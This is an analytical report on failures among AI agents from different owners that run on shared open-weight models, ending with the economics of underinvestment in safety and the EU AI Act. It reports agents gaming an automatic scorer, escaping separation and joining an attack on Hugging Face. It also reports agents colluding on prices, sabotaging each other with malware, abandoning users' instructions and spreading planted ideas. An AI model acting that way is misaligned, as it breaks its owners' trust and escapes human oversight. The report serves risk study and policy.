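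Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a dataset contains 1,000 randomly chosen people. The chance that it includes nobody with the condition is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If so, every model trained on it may fail these patients. With 5,000 people, the chance of including nobody with the condition falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data of this kind can reduce the joint error.

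Their treatment of shared parent models applies most directly to open weights. Let q be the chance that a derivative of a given parent is wrong about a particular case. The value of q varies from parent to parent. If k deployers fine-tune independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is

the average of q^k, if they share one parent

(the average of q)^k, if each has a separately trained parent

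Sharing a parent model never lowers the chance that all the deployers fail together. For example, suppose one parent in ten has a blind spot that makes all its derivatives fail on a certain case, and derivatives of the other parents never fail on it. Three deployers have a 10% chance of all failing if they share a parent, but a 0.1% chance if they use three separately trained parents. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair such a blind spot.

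They did not test this on language models, and real parent models trained on much of the same internet text would be less independent than those in the example. The calculation still explains why the thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face may offer less variety than one would expect from their number. A deployer can get a more independent check from ordinary software, such as a fixed spending limit, because the limit still holds when the model misreads an invoice.

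## How agents run by different owners fail through their interactions

Copies of one model can fail on the same day without exchanging messages. Agents can also cause harm by interacting, even if each works as its owner intended. For example, a supplier's agent might hold an order until payment arrives, while the buyer's agent holds payment until the order arrives.

Agents run by different owners still rarely meet in business. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for the Australian government and found that they rarely connect separate agents on purpose. They expect more contact between organisations as customers and suppliers adopt their own agents. Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments in which one team ran all the agents, usually on closed models.

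### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. The researchers demonstrated this by fine-tuning two copies of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 as drivers. One learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian convention of moving left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

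Two countries' traffic rules may differ, but either works if everyone on the road follows it. Real traffic seldom mixes the two, but businesses do differ in their procedures. Two deployers could create a similar mismatch by fine-tuning the same open-weight model on their own records. One company's agent might learn to treat silence as consent, while its partner's agent learns to treat it as refusal.

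Conflict, in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with requests, up to 30 a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. They would almost certainly all have done better by taking turns.

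Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark in which agents shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. Anthropic put three to eight of its closed Claude agents into a pricing game in which all of them paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market normally undercut each other until their prices are close to wholesale. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without direct communication, by reading the public listings. A shop owner who tells an agent to maximise profit could join a cartel this way without knowing it.

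Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and could get worse as the agents become more capable.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Each of the two GPT-3.5 drivers would have done well among cars that followed its own rule. A tester could find the fault only by putting them on the same road. Nobody could test every pair among thousands of differently configured agents, let alone every larger group.

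A group can also do badly at a task that each member could do alone. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts given to every agent favoured the wrong option, while facts given only to individual agents showed which option was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups reached a majority for the right option in only 17% to 36% of 400 runs, though groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, did so in about 85%.

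Instructions that are harmless individually can conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models. With every model, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, in some cases with self-replicating malware. Most episodes with two older models ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

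A truce between agents can still be a bad result for their owners. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. If the agents had belonged to three companies, two would have lost the work they requested because of an agreement they had never seen. But separate companies rarely give each other's agents such wide access to one machine, so this kind of sabotage is more likely within a company than between companies.

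In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites research showing that agents that each accept human correction can resist it as a group. Anderson also found very few tests of groups of agents in the documents that developers publish with new models.

### How far one fault can spread

Suppose an agent misreads a delivery date and passes the mistake to agents at other companies, which pass it on in turn. Let R be the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes the fault. The first agent affects R others, those affect R² more, and so on, so the average total is

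1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If S is the total, everything after the first term is R × S, so S = 1 + R × S, which gives S = 1/(1 − R). This holds only if R is below 1.

| R | Average number of agents reached | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 |

The last column assumes that the number of agents each agent affects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events. Under this assumption, most cascades are tiny and a few are very large, so a company could see dozens of small ones and still not know how large the next might be.

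When R is above 1, the number of newly affected agents tends to grow at every step until the fault runs out of agents it can affect or someone stops it. Many faults still die out early by chance (about 42% at R = 1.5).

R can be split into two factors:

R = c × p

Here c is the number of new agents that an affected agent contacts before someone corrects it, and p is the chance that it passes the fault to each of them. Connecting agents to more partners or leaving a fault uncorrected for longer raises c. Letting agents accept messages without checking them raises p, as does removing the employee who used to read each message first.

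### Experiments on spread between agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured p for ideas designed to spread. They wrote instructions that gave an agent an idea and urged it to recruit others, then had an AI model repeatedly rewrite the most successful versions. In one experiment, an affected agent briefly exchanged messages with an unaffected one. Both agents then lost the conversation and kept only their files. The researchers counted the second agent as affected if its files would probably lead it to pass the idea on.

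For ideas that made agents take some action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting files, p depended on where the agent had saved the idea. It was 55% if the idea was in the agent's standing instructions, which load whenever it starts, and 17% if it was in another file. Far more agents had saved the idea in their standing instructions, so the average was about 50%. At that average, an idea spreads if each affected agent meets more than two new agents.

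The researchers also planted ideas in one member of a team of six coding agents. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among copies of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, and also of Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models resisted it. But greater capability doesn't guarantee resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in the experiment with pairs.

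The risk was easy to reduce. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, even to ideas that the researchers had tried to adapt to the warning. Agents with a job to do often did not pass the idea on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present danger real but limited. Anderson agrees that it is easy to mitigate for now, but adds that it may seem so partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

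Nobody designs an accidental fault to be persuasive, so its p should usually be lower than in these experiments. But the warning may help less against accidental faults, because an agent on guard against strange ideas would have no reason to question a wrong delivery date, which looks like any other date.

The simple formula also gives every contact the same weight. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, a set of experiments published in October 2026, agents' chance of adopting a claim followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Beliefs spread further in networks with tight clusters, where an agent can hear the same claim from several neighbours. Removing a belief from a group was harder than preventing the group from adopting it.

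### Tight coupling and the Flash Crash

The formula for R leaves out speed, which determines whether anyone has time to intervene. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified risky technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. According to AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety, a system is complex in Perrow's sense when no operator can immediately foresee what an action will do, and tightly coupled when its processes depend on time and are hard to interrupt once started. Perrow argued that a system with both properties becomes more likely to have a major accident over time, whatever its operators do to make it safer.

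Agents that trade messages across companies at machine speed could have both properties. Perrow also warned that precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, as at Chernobyl, where a test of a safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from MIT, argues that his theory has limitations and proposes another approach to designing safe systems.

The best historical case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which took place within minutes and involved trading programs with different owners. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the official finding. An investor wanted to protect a portfolio of shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The investor's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

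High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds during the worst of the crash, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading made the market look busy, so the investor's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.

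The fall then spread to shares, because other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares. According to CNNMoney (2010), the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before prices recovered. In this account, the damage came more from programs with different rules reacting to each other than from programs with the same rule.

The market was already nervous about European debt on the day of the crash. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, concluded that there was no single culprit. Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reports that some traders also doubted the official explanation. The crash is evidence about fast, connected software in general rather than about AI agents.

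### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had tens of thousands of active agents belonging to different owners. Their posts about founding a religion and replacing humanity made headlines. If the agents had led one another to write these posts, Moltbook would be strong evidence that behaviour spreads between agents with different owners.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from human direction by looking at when they posted. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person who tells an agent to post breaks this rhythm. For each agent, Li calculated

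coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by humans. None of the six famous phenomena that Li traced had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

The percentages are uncertain. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation, but points out that an agent can post irregularly because someone mentioned it or because its owner's laptop was off. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The irregular posters returned first, which suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners had written or ordered the posts.

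Regular posting doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People also got around Moltbook's checks and ran spam campaigns. Li cites a security company's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Humans therefore shaped much of the activity, but the exact share is unknown.

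The agents seem to have had little effect on one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and that no agent had a lasting influence. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that about 18% of posts in one sample of 39,026 urged other agents to do something. But *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld norms. That paper had records of what agents wrote, but not of what they did on their owners' machines.

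Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook and found several attempts, none very successful. Their own ideas also failed on a private copy of the site, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. Their ideas spread moderately there only when they added an ordinary computer virus. The reproduction number R on Moltbook was probably well below 1 for ideas that spread through posts alone.

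### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Agents influenced one another much more strongly in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the test for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible by mistake, and meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

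Many of the agents had been given impossible exercises and wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group, and some risked failing their own exercises to help the others.

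METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They warn that those agents made mistakes. The 90% figure is also weak evidence about ordinary agents because, as Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

The incident shows that agents can make contact through a shared service that nobody intended for communication, and that a group can then do things its members probably could not have done alone. Companies that run separate agents also share services, such as code libraries and cloud storage, so the same could happen among agents with different owners.

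These agents all belonged to OpenAI, about 95% of them ran on one experimental closed model, and they had similar exercises and a common reason to cheat. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to work with other agents might also have contributed to their cooperation. Agents from a bank, a shop and a clinic would have less in common, so this case doesn't show that agents with different owners would join forces so readily.

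If agents with many owners did act together, they would be harder to stop because no single company could switch them all off. Even OpenAI, which controlled all of its agents, struggled to stop them. It unknowingly wiped an earlier message board on 6 July while fixing a security fault, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

### Protocols, identification and limits on contact

A shared protocol (an agreed set of rules for communication) should work best against miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same goal, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. A single message, "I'm moving right", could have helped the two GPT-3.5 drivers.

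The evidence is weaker when interests differ. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on good practice might prevent floods like the 2.4 million requests, but says this would depend on the models and their instructions. When it had groups of agents build a computer game, assigning them roles or a chief executive made little difference. Communication can also do harm, as when the private channel in the pricing game helped the sellers fix prices. A marketplace might, for instance, let agents discuss delivery times but keep a record of any talk about prices.

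Identification would link each agent to a responsible owner. Reid and colleagues argue that other safeguards depend on identity registries and shared logs, because nobody can exclude or correct an agent without knowing which one it is. With open-weight models, each deployment needs its own identity, since thousands of owners can run the same weights with different instructions.

Moltbook offers some evidence that a site's operator can curb coordinated accounts. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, with closely coordinated timing. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. But no single operator has that power over agents that meet on the open internet.

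Lasting identities also let agents learn which others to trust. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could in principle identify the liar, because the sources stayed the same and their reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Lasting identities are therefore more useful to agents that can keep track of who misled them.

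Limits on contact reduce c. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first affected agent reach only one teammate, few ideas spread to the rest of the team. However, the researchers had developed those ideas in a fully connected team, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of limiting contact. With a p of 50%, keeping R below 1 would require each affected agent to contact fewer than two new agents before someone corrected it, which is impractical for an agent that deals with hundreds of customers. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a limit on contact is only as effective as the separation between the underlying systems.

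Lowering p may be more practical. If a fraction v of all agents carry a warning that makes them immune, and agents meet at random, R falls to (1 − v) × R. An idea with an R of 2 would then stop growing once more than half the agents carried the warning, and the owners of the other agents would be safer even if they did nothing.

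## Why deployers invest too little in shared safety, and what could change that

An owner who warns an agent against self-spreading ideas also protects the agents it talks to, but does all the work alone. The same is true of an owner who closes an exposed server or tests a fine-tuned model. Deployers can therefore do too little for safety even if all of them are sensible.

### The interdependent security game

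*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airlines to explain the problem. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected the bag. That was an attack, but the paper's reasoning also applies to accidents.

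Suppose two companies' agents exchange orders and files. Each company can pay c for a precaution, such as thorough testing, that stops failures from starting in its own agent. Without the precaution, a company's own agent fails with probability p, at a loss of L. The company also passes a failure on to its partner with probability q, and the partner's own precaution can't stop that. The table shows one company's expected cost.

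| | Partner invests | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company invests | c | c + qL |
| Company does not | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because the model assumes that a second failure adds no damage to the first. If the partner invests, the company should invest when

c < pL

If the partner does not, the company should invest when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

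c < p(1 − q)L

If p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 90, the first limit is 100 and the second is 80, so each company will invest only if it expects its partner to invest. Both investing and neither investing are stable outcomes, because neither company can gain by changing course alone. But each company's expected cost is 90 if both invest and 280 if neither does.

At this price, a credible promise from each company would be enough. If the precaution cost 150, each company would do better by breaking its promise, even though both would prefer paying 150 to losing 280. The companies would then need a binding rule or a payment. Kunreuther and Heal compare this second case to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

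Adding companies can weaken the incentive further, depending on how failures spread. A bomb explodes only once, so a careless airline endangers one other plane at a time, whereas one infected machine on a computer network can harm all the others. The table shows the most a company would pay for the precaution if no other company invested, using the same p, q and L.

| Companies | A failure can reach one other | A failure can reach all others |
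|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 81 | 41 |
| 10 | 82 | 13 |
| 20 | 82 | 1.4 |

For n companies, the last column is p(1 − q)^(n−1)L, which falls towards zero as n grows. A company with many careless partners will probably suffer a failure anyway, so it gains little by preventing its own.

The same formula shows how a group can escape underinvestment. If k of the other companies are careless, a company will pay up to p(1 − q)^k L for the precaution. Suppose ten companies share a network and the precaution costs 50. At least six must commit to it before the rest will follow, because each of the other four then faces at most three careless companies and will pay up to 51.

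These results depend heavily on the assumption that a second failure adds no damage. That roughly fits a leak of patient records, since a second leak of the same records does less harm than the first, but not misfiled invoices, each of which costs money. If losses add up, the precaution saves pL whatever the partner does, so one company's carelessness no longer weakens the other's incentive to take it. But a company would still ignore the loss of qL that it imposes on its partner.

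Some precautions, probably including the warning against self-spreading ideas, also stop failures that arrive from outside, as a vaccine does. This reverses the incentive, because a company needs less protection when its partners are protected. Kunreuther and Heal expect that some people will then protect themselves and others won't. Nobody seems to have measured p, q or c for real AI deployers, so we can use the game to explain why they might underinvest but not to estimate by how much.

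### The unilateralist's curse

The companies in the game know what the precaution is worth, but a person who publishes a derivative model has to guess whether it will do more good than harm. If many people could publish something similar, whether it gets published depends on the most optimistic of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but one was enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

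In their model, N well-meaning people each estimate the value of a step that is in fact harmful. Their estimates contain random errors, and anyone whose estimate comes out positive goes ahead. If each person misjudges the step with probability m, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − m)^N

If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates, each person has about a 16% chance (m) of wrongly judging the action to be beneficial. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is then about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty, even if nobody is selfish or biased towards acting.

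Suppose twenty groups have each modified an open-weight model to finish long jobs without stopping for approval. Nineteen withhold their versions because they think the models are too likely to delete something important, but the twentieth publishes its version. Anyone can then copy the weights, so the others' restraint achieves nothing. A formula that treats the groups' judgments as independent overstates this danger if they all rely on the same safety test, because their errors will be similar and twenty groups will act more like a few.

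Developers of original models are in a similar position. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, then released it after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. That doesn't prove either company misjudged anything. But if every developer compares its model only with those already available, one careless release makes later ones look acceptable.

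Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. First, people can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, each person can correct for the curse privately, by asking what the step is worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one example, where the true values and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. Third, they can leave the decision to a vote, a law or an institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines.

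The microbiologists belonged to a recognisable profession, but makers of derivatives often don't know who else is working on the same thing. The private correction suits them best because it requires no contact between them, but it relies on people doubting their own judgement. A model hub could act as the institution by requiring a second opinion before it hosts certain derivatives, though a determined maker could publish elsewhere.

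Critics reply that progress often comes from people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, though they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. For open-weight models, the strongest reason for caution is that a maker can publish a good derivative later but can never withdraw a bad one. Requiring a vote on an ordinary derivative, such as one that writes letters, would cause delay and prevent very little harm.

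### Staged release and warnings from model hubs

A developer can offer a model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, so that problems can surface while it can still withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

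A hosted stage would help most with rare faults in the original model, such as Qwen's unrequested upload, because the developer could search the logs of millions of calls for them. But it would miss faults that appear only after fine-tuning or on a deployer's own machine. The developer would bear most of the burden, because it would have to pay for the servers and might lose users to a rival that publishes its weights immediately.

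In a stricter version, the developer publishes only some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its servers. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that researchers still have to make such split models secure, efficient and competitive. The models would also need a connection to the developer's servers, so a farmer without a phone signal couldn't use them. Staged release is promising in theory, but its effect on accidents has not yet been measured.

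After the weights are public, a hub such as Hugging Face can still put a warning on the model's page. It could also copy the warning to the pages of all known derivatives, since many of them name the parent model. Casper describes research into inferring a model's parent when its maker doesn't name it. This would be a modest amount of work for the hub, but a mistaken warning could drive away a maker's users, and the hub would have to rule on disputed reports such as Cohere's. The warning also wouldn't reach anyone who had already downloaded the file and never returned to the page.

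### Secure defaults and hosting firms

Ollama's developers could make it refuse outside connections until the owner sets a password. This would protect people who have never heard of the problem, but it would take some programming work and break a few setups. The security company Tenable gave open access to Ollama the maximum severity score of 10 in March 2026, insecurestack reports, yet Ollama's documentation treats deleting a model without a password as normal behaviour.

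Secure defaults probably achieve the most for the effort of these measures. They make the precaution almost effortless, so a deployer's decision to take it no longer depends much on whether other deployers are careful. The evidence is indirect but reasonable, since the exposed servers became public when someone changed one setting. Researchers could test the effect with little effort by repeating their scans after a change in the default. Servers that never receive updates would stay open, and a password would not fix a fault in the model itself.

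Hosting firms could make similar changes to the machines they rent out. insecurestack found about 7,600 open Ollama servers in the European Union, 3,550 of them in Germany. It blames cloud companies such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH for promoting self-hosted AI with tutorials and one-click templates but little security advice. A law could require these companies to offer templates that keep servers closed to the public by default, scan their networks for open servers and warn the customers who run them.

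Such a duty would put the cost on companies that profit from the rentals and already have the technical staff. They also have their customers' billing details, so they can contact owners whom outside researchers can't identify. But insecurestack didn't compare hosts that give good advice with hosts that don't, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. Many open servers are also on home connections, where only the internet provider could pass on a warning.

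### Incident reporting

A company that reports an accident gets little in return. The damage has already happened, the report takes staff time, and customers may read about it. Almost all the benefit goes to other deployers of the same model, who can look for the fault before it harms them. In the game, pL for this precaution is close to zero, so even a report that takes little effort may not be worth making voluntarily.

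A regulator can make reporting compulsory, or make it less burdensome by keeping reports confidential and the form short. In draft guidelines on the EU's rules for serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) says that reports should help authorities take corrective measures in time and should build public trust. The Commission also wants the rules to match the OECD's international reporting framework where possible. Common categories would make it easier to connect accidents across borders, since a fault in a shared model may cause a single accident in each of fifty countries.

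Collecting reports only of serious harm would miss many useful warnings. Yue's agent deleted emails and Qwen's upload failed, but the EU's rules for high-risk systems would not normally cover either event. Aviation-style reporting of near misses would catch more of them, but it would also produce many reports of isolated events, like the engineer's one strange command, that mean little until someone compares them. Requiring more reports would help little if the regulator lacked the resources to read them.

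### Liability, insurance and industry rules

If each company had to pay for the harm it passed on, it would count its partner's losses as its own. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a company would then invest whenever

c < (p + q)L

In the example, the limit rises to 300, so liability would lead a deployer to take the precaution even if it cost 150. Liability also seems fair, because the cost of the harm falls on whoever caused it.

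Proving the cause is much harder. After the Lockerbie bombing, experts needed months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. When an agent built on an open-weight model deletes a customer's records, the fault may lie with the developer, the person who fine-tuned or compressed the model, the agent program or the deployer's settings. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that responsibility is harder to establish because these contributors are often in different countries. A deployer that kept no logs may be unable to prove what went wrong. Even when the responsible party is identified, it may be a three-person firm that can't pay for the damage.

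Insurers could charge careful deployers lower premiums. However, if two companies in the example have different insurers and one company is careless, the other's insurer saves only 80 when its customer takes the precaution, and a discount of that size doesn't cover the cost of 90. If one insurer covered both companies, it could require both to take the precaution and give each a discount of 100. Insurance can also make deployers less careful if the insurer can't check what they do, so the policy would need inspections or a large excess.

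A single insurer that covers every clinic has good reason to demand precautions, but it would have to pay every clinic at once if their shared model failed. It might therefore charge more for dependence on a popular model, which would give deployers a reason to diversify.

A fine is simpler, but it works only if a regulator can find out who skipped the precaution. In the two-company example, a fine of just over 10 for not investing makes investing worthwhile for each company whatever the other does, and each saves 190 compared with what it would lose if neither invested. In a ten-company network where one failure can reach everyone, the fine would have to be about 77.

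Companies can also enforce rules on one another. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require bag screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. Similarly, an online marketplace could admit only agents whose owners had passed a test of their permissions. It would need to identify only the owners who want to trade there, rather than everyone who runs a model. The figures for liability, insurance and fines all come from a theoretical example, so they illustrate how the incentives work rather than how well AI deployers would respond.

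### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Deployers have duties mainly when they use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk. These include sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview. A company that deploys such a system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The Act's text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, also requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If deployers think the system may be dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

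Hobbyists have none of these duties, because the legal definition of a deployer, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes, excludes personal, non-professional use. Companies don't have them yet either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had been published by October.

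According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company also takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. A lender that built a loan assessor from a general-purpose chatbot would therefore have to show that the new system met the Act's requirements.

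The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documents, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what help it will give. The exemption for free, open-source components excludes general-purpose models, but it is hard to see how Alibaba could sign an agreement with every lender that downloads Qwen.

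Fine-tuning by itself rarely creates such duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the limit for ordinary models is a third of 10^23 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion weights on six million tokens of letters takes about 3 × 10^17 operations, around 100,000 times less than that limit. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

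The limit spares small firms much paperwork, but it measures the amount of training, not the damage to safety. The earlier experiments showed that training on a few thousand harmless examples can remove many of a model's refusals. The publisher of such a derivative would usually have no duty as a model provider to test for lost refusals. A deployer with a high-risk use would have to deal with the consequences, perhaps without knowing that the publisher had changed more than the model's style.

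Developers of free, open-source models also have fewer duties. They don't have to prepare documentation for the companies that build on their models, though they must still publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, which under the Act are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess the risks and report serious incidents, but they will usually learn of an accident on a private server only if the deployer tells them.

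A clinic that uses an agent only to write letters probably has no high-risk system. Its main duty in this area is to support its staff's "AI literacy", their understanding of the systems they use. The July amendment weakened even that duty, since a deployer no longer has to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Most of the accidents described so far involved ordinary office work or computer tasks, so the Act's strongest rules would not have covered them.

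### Cost, anonymous owners and foreign publishers

Compliance burdens small deployers most, because a document that takes a week to write takes a much larger share of a three-person firm's time than of a bank's. In the July regulation, the EU admits that the Act proved a heavier burden than expected and lets small companies use simpler documentation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mainly gained time.

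The game makes this objection more precise. In the two-company example, a compulsory precaution leaves both companies better off if it costs less than 280, but above that the rule costs them more than the failures do. Requiring a password easily meets that condition, while requiring a clinic to run 300,000 test calls before every update almost certainly does not. Small deployers are also the least likely to do the work voluntarily, which is a reason to give them safer software instead of more paperwork.

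Regulators also have trouble finding the people they regulate. insecurestack points out that European laws on cybersecurity and data protection assume that an authority can identify who operates a service and what it does. From outside, a student's experiment looks the same as a server that handles a bank's customer data. Requirements for hosting firms and software makers avoid much of this problem, because regulators can enforce them without identifying each deployer. Liability is still affected, because a victim has to find the owner before suing.

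Foreign publishers are a harder problem. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open, and that licence terms are difficult to enforce. Bostrom and colleagues show that national laws only shift the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. If one country lets someone host a derivative, other governments can't keep it off their citizens' computers.

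### What a country without a frontier developer can do

A government with no frontier developer in its country can do little about how others train or release models. It can do much more about accidents, because its laws cover the hospitals, banks and hosting firms that run the models there. Even in the EU, national authorities supervise most deployers. The Commission's AI Office takes over mainly when the same corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it.

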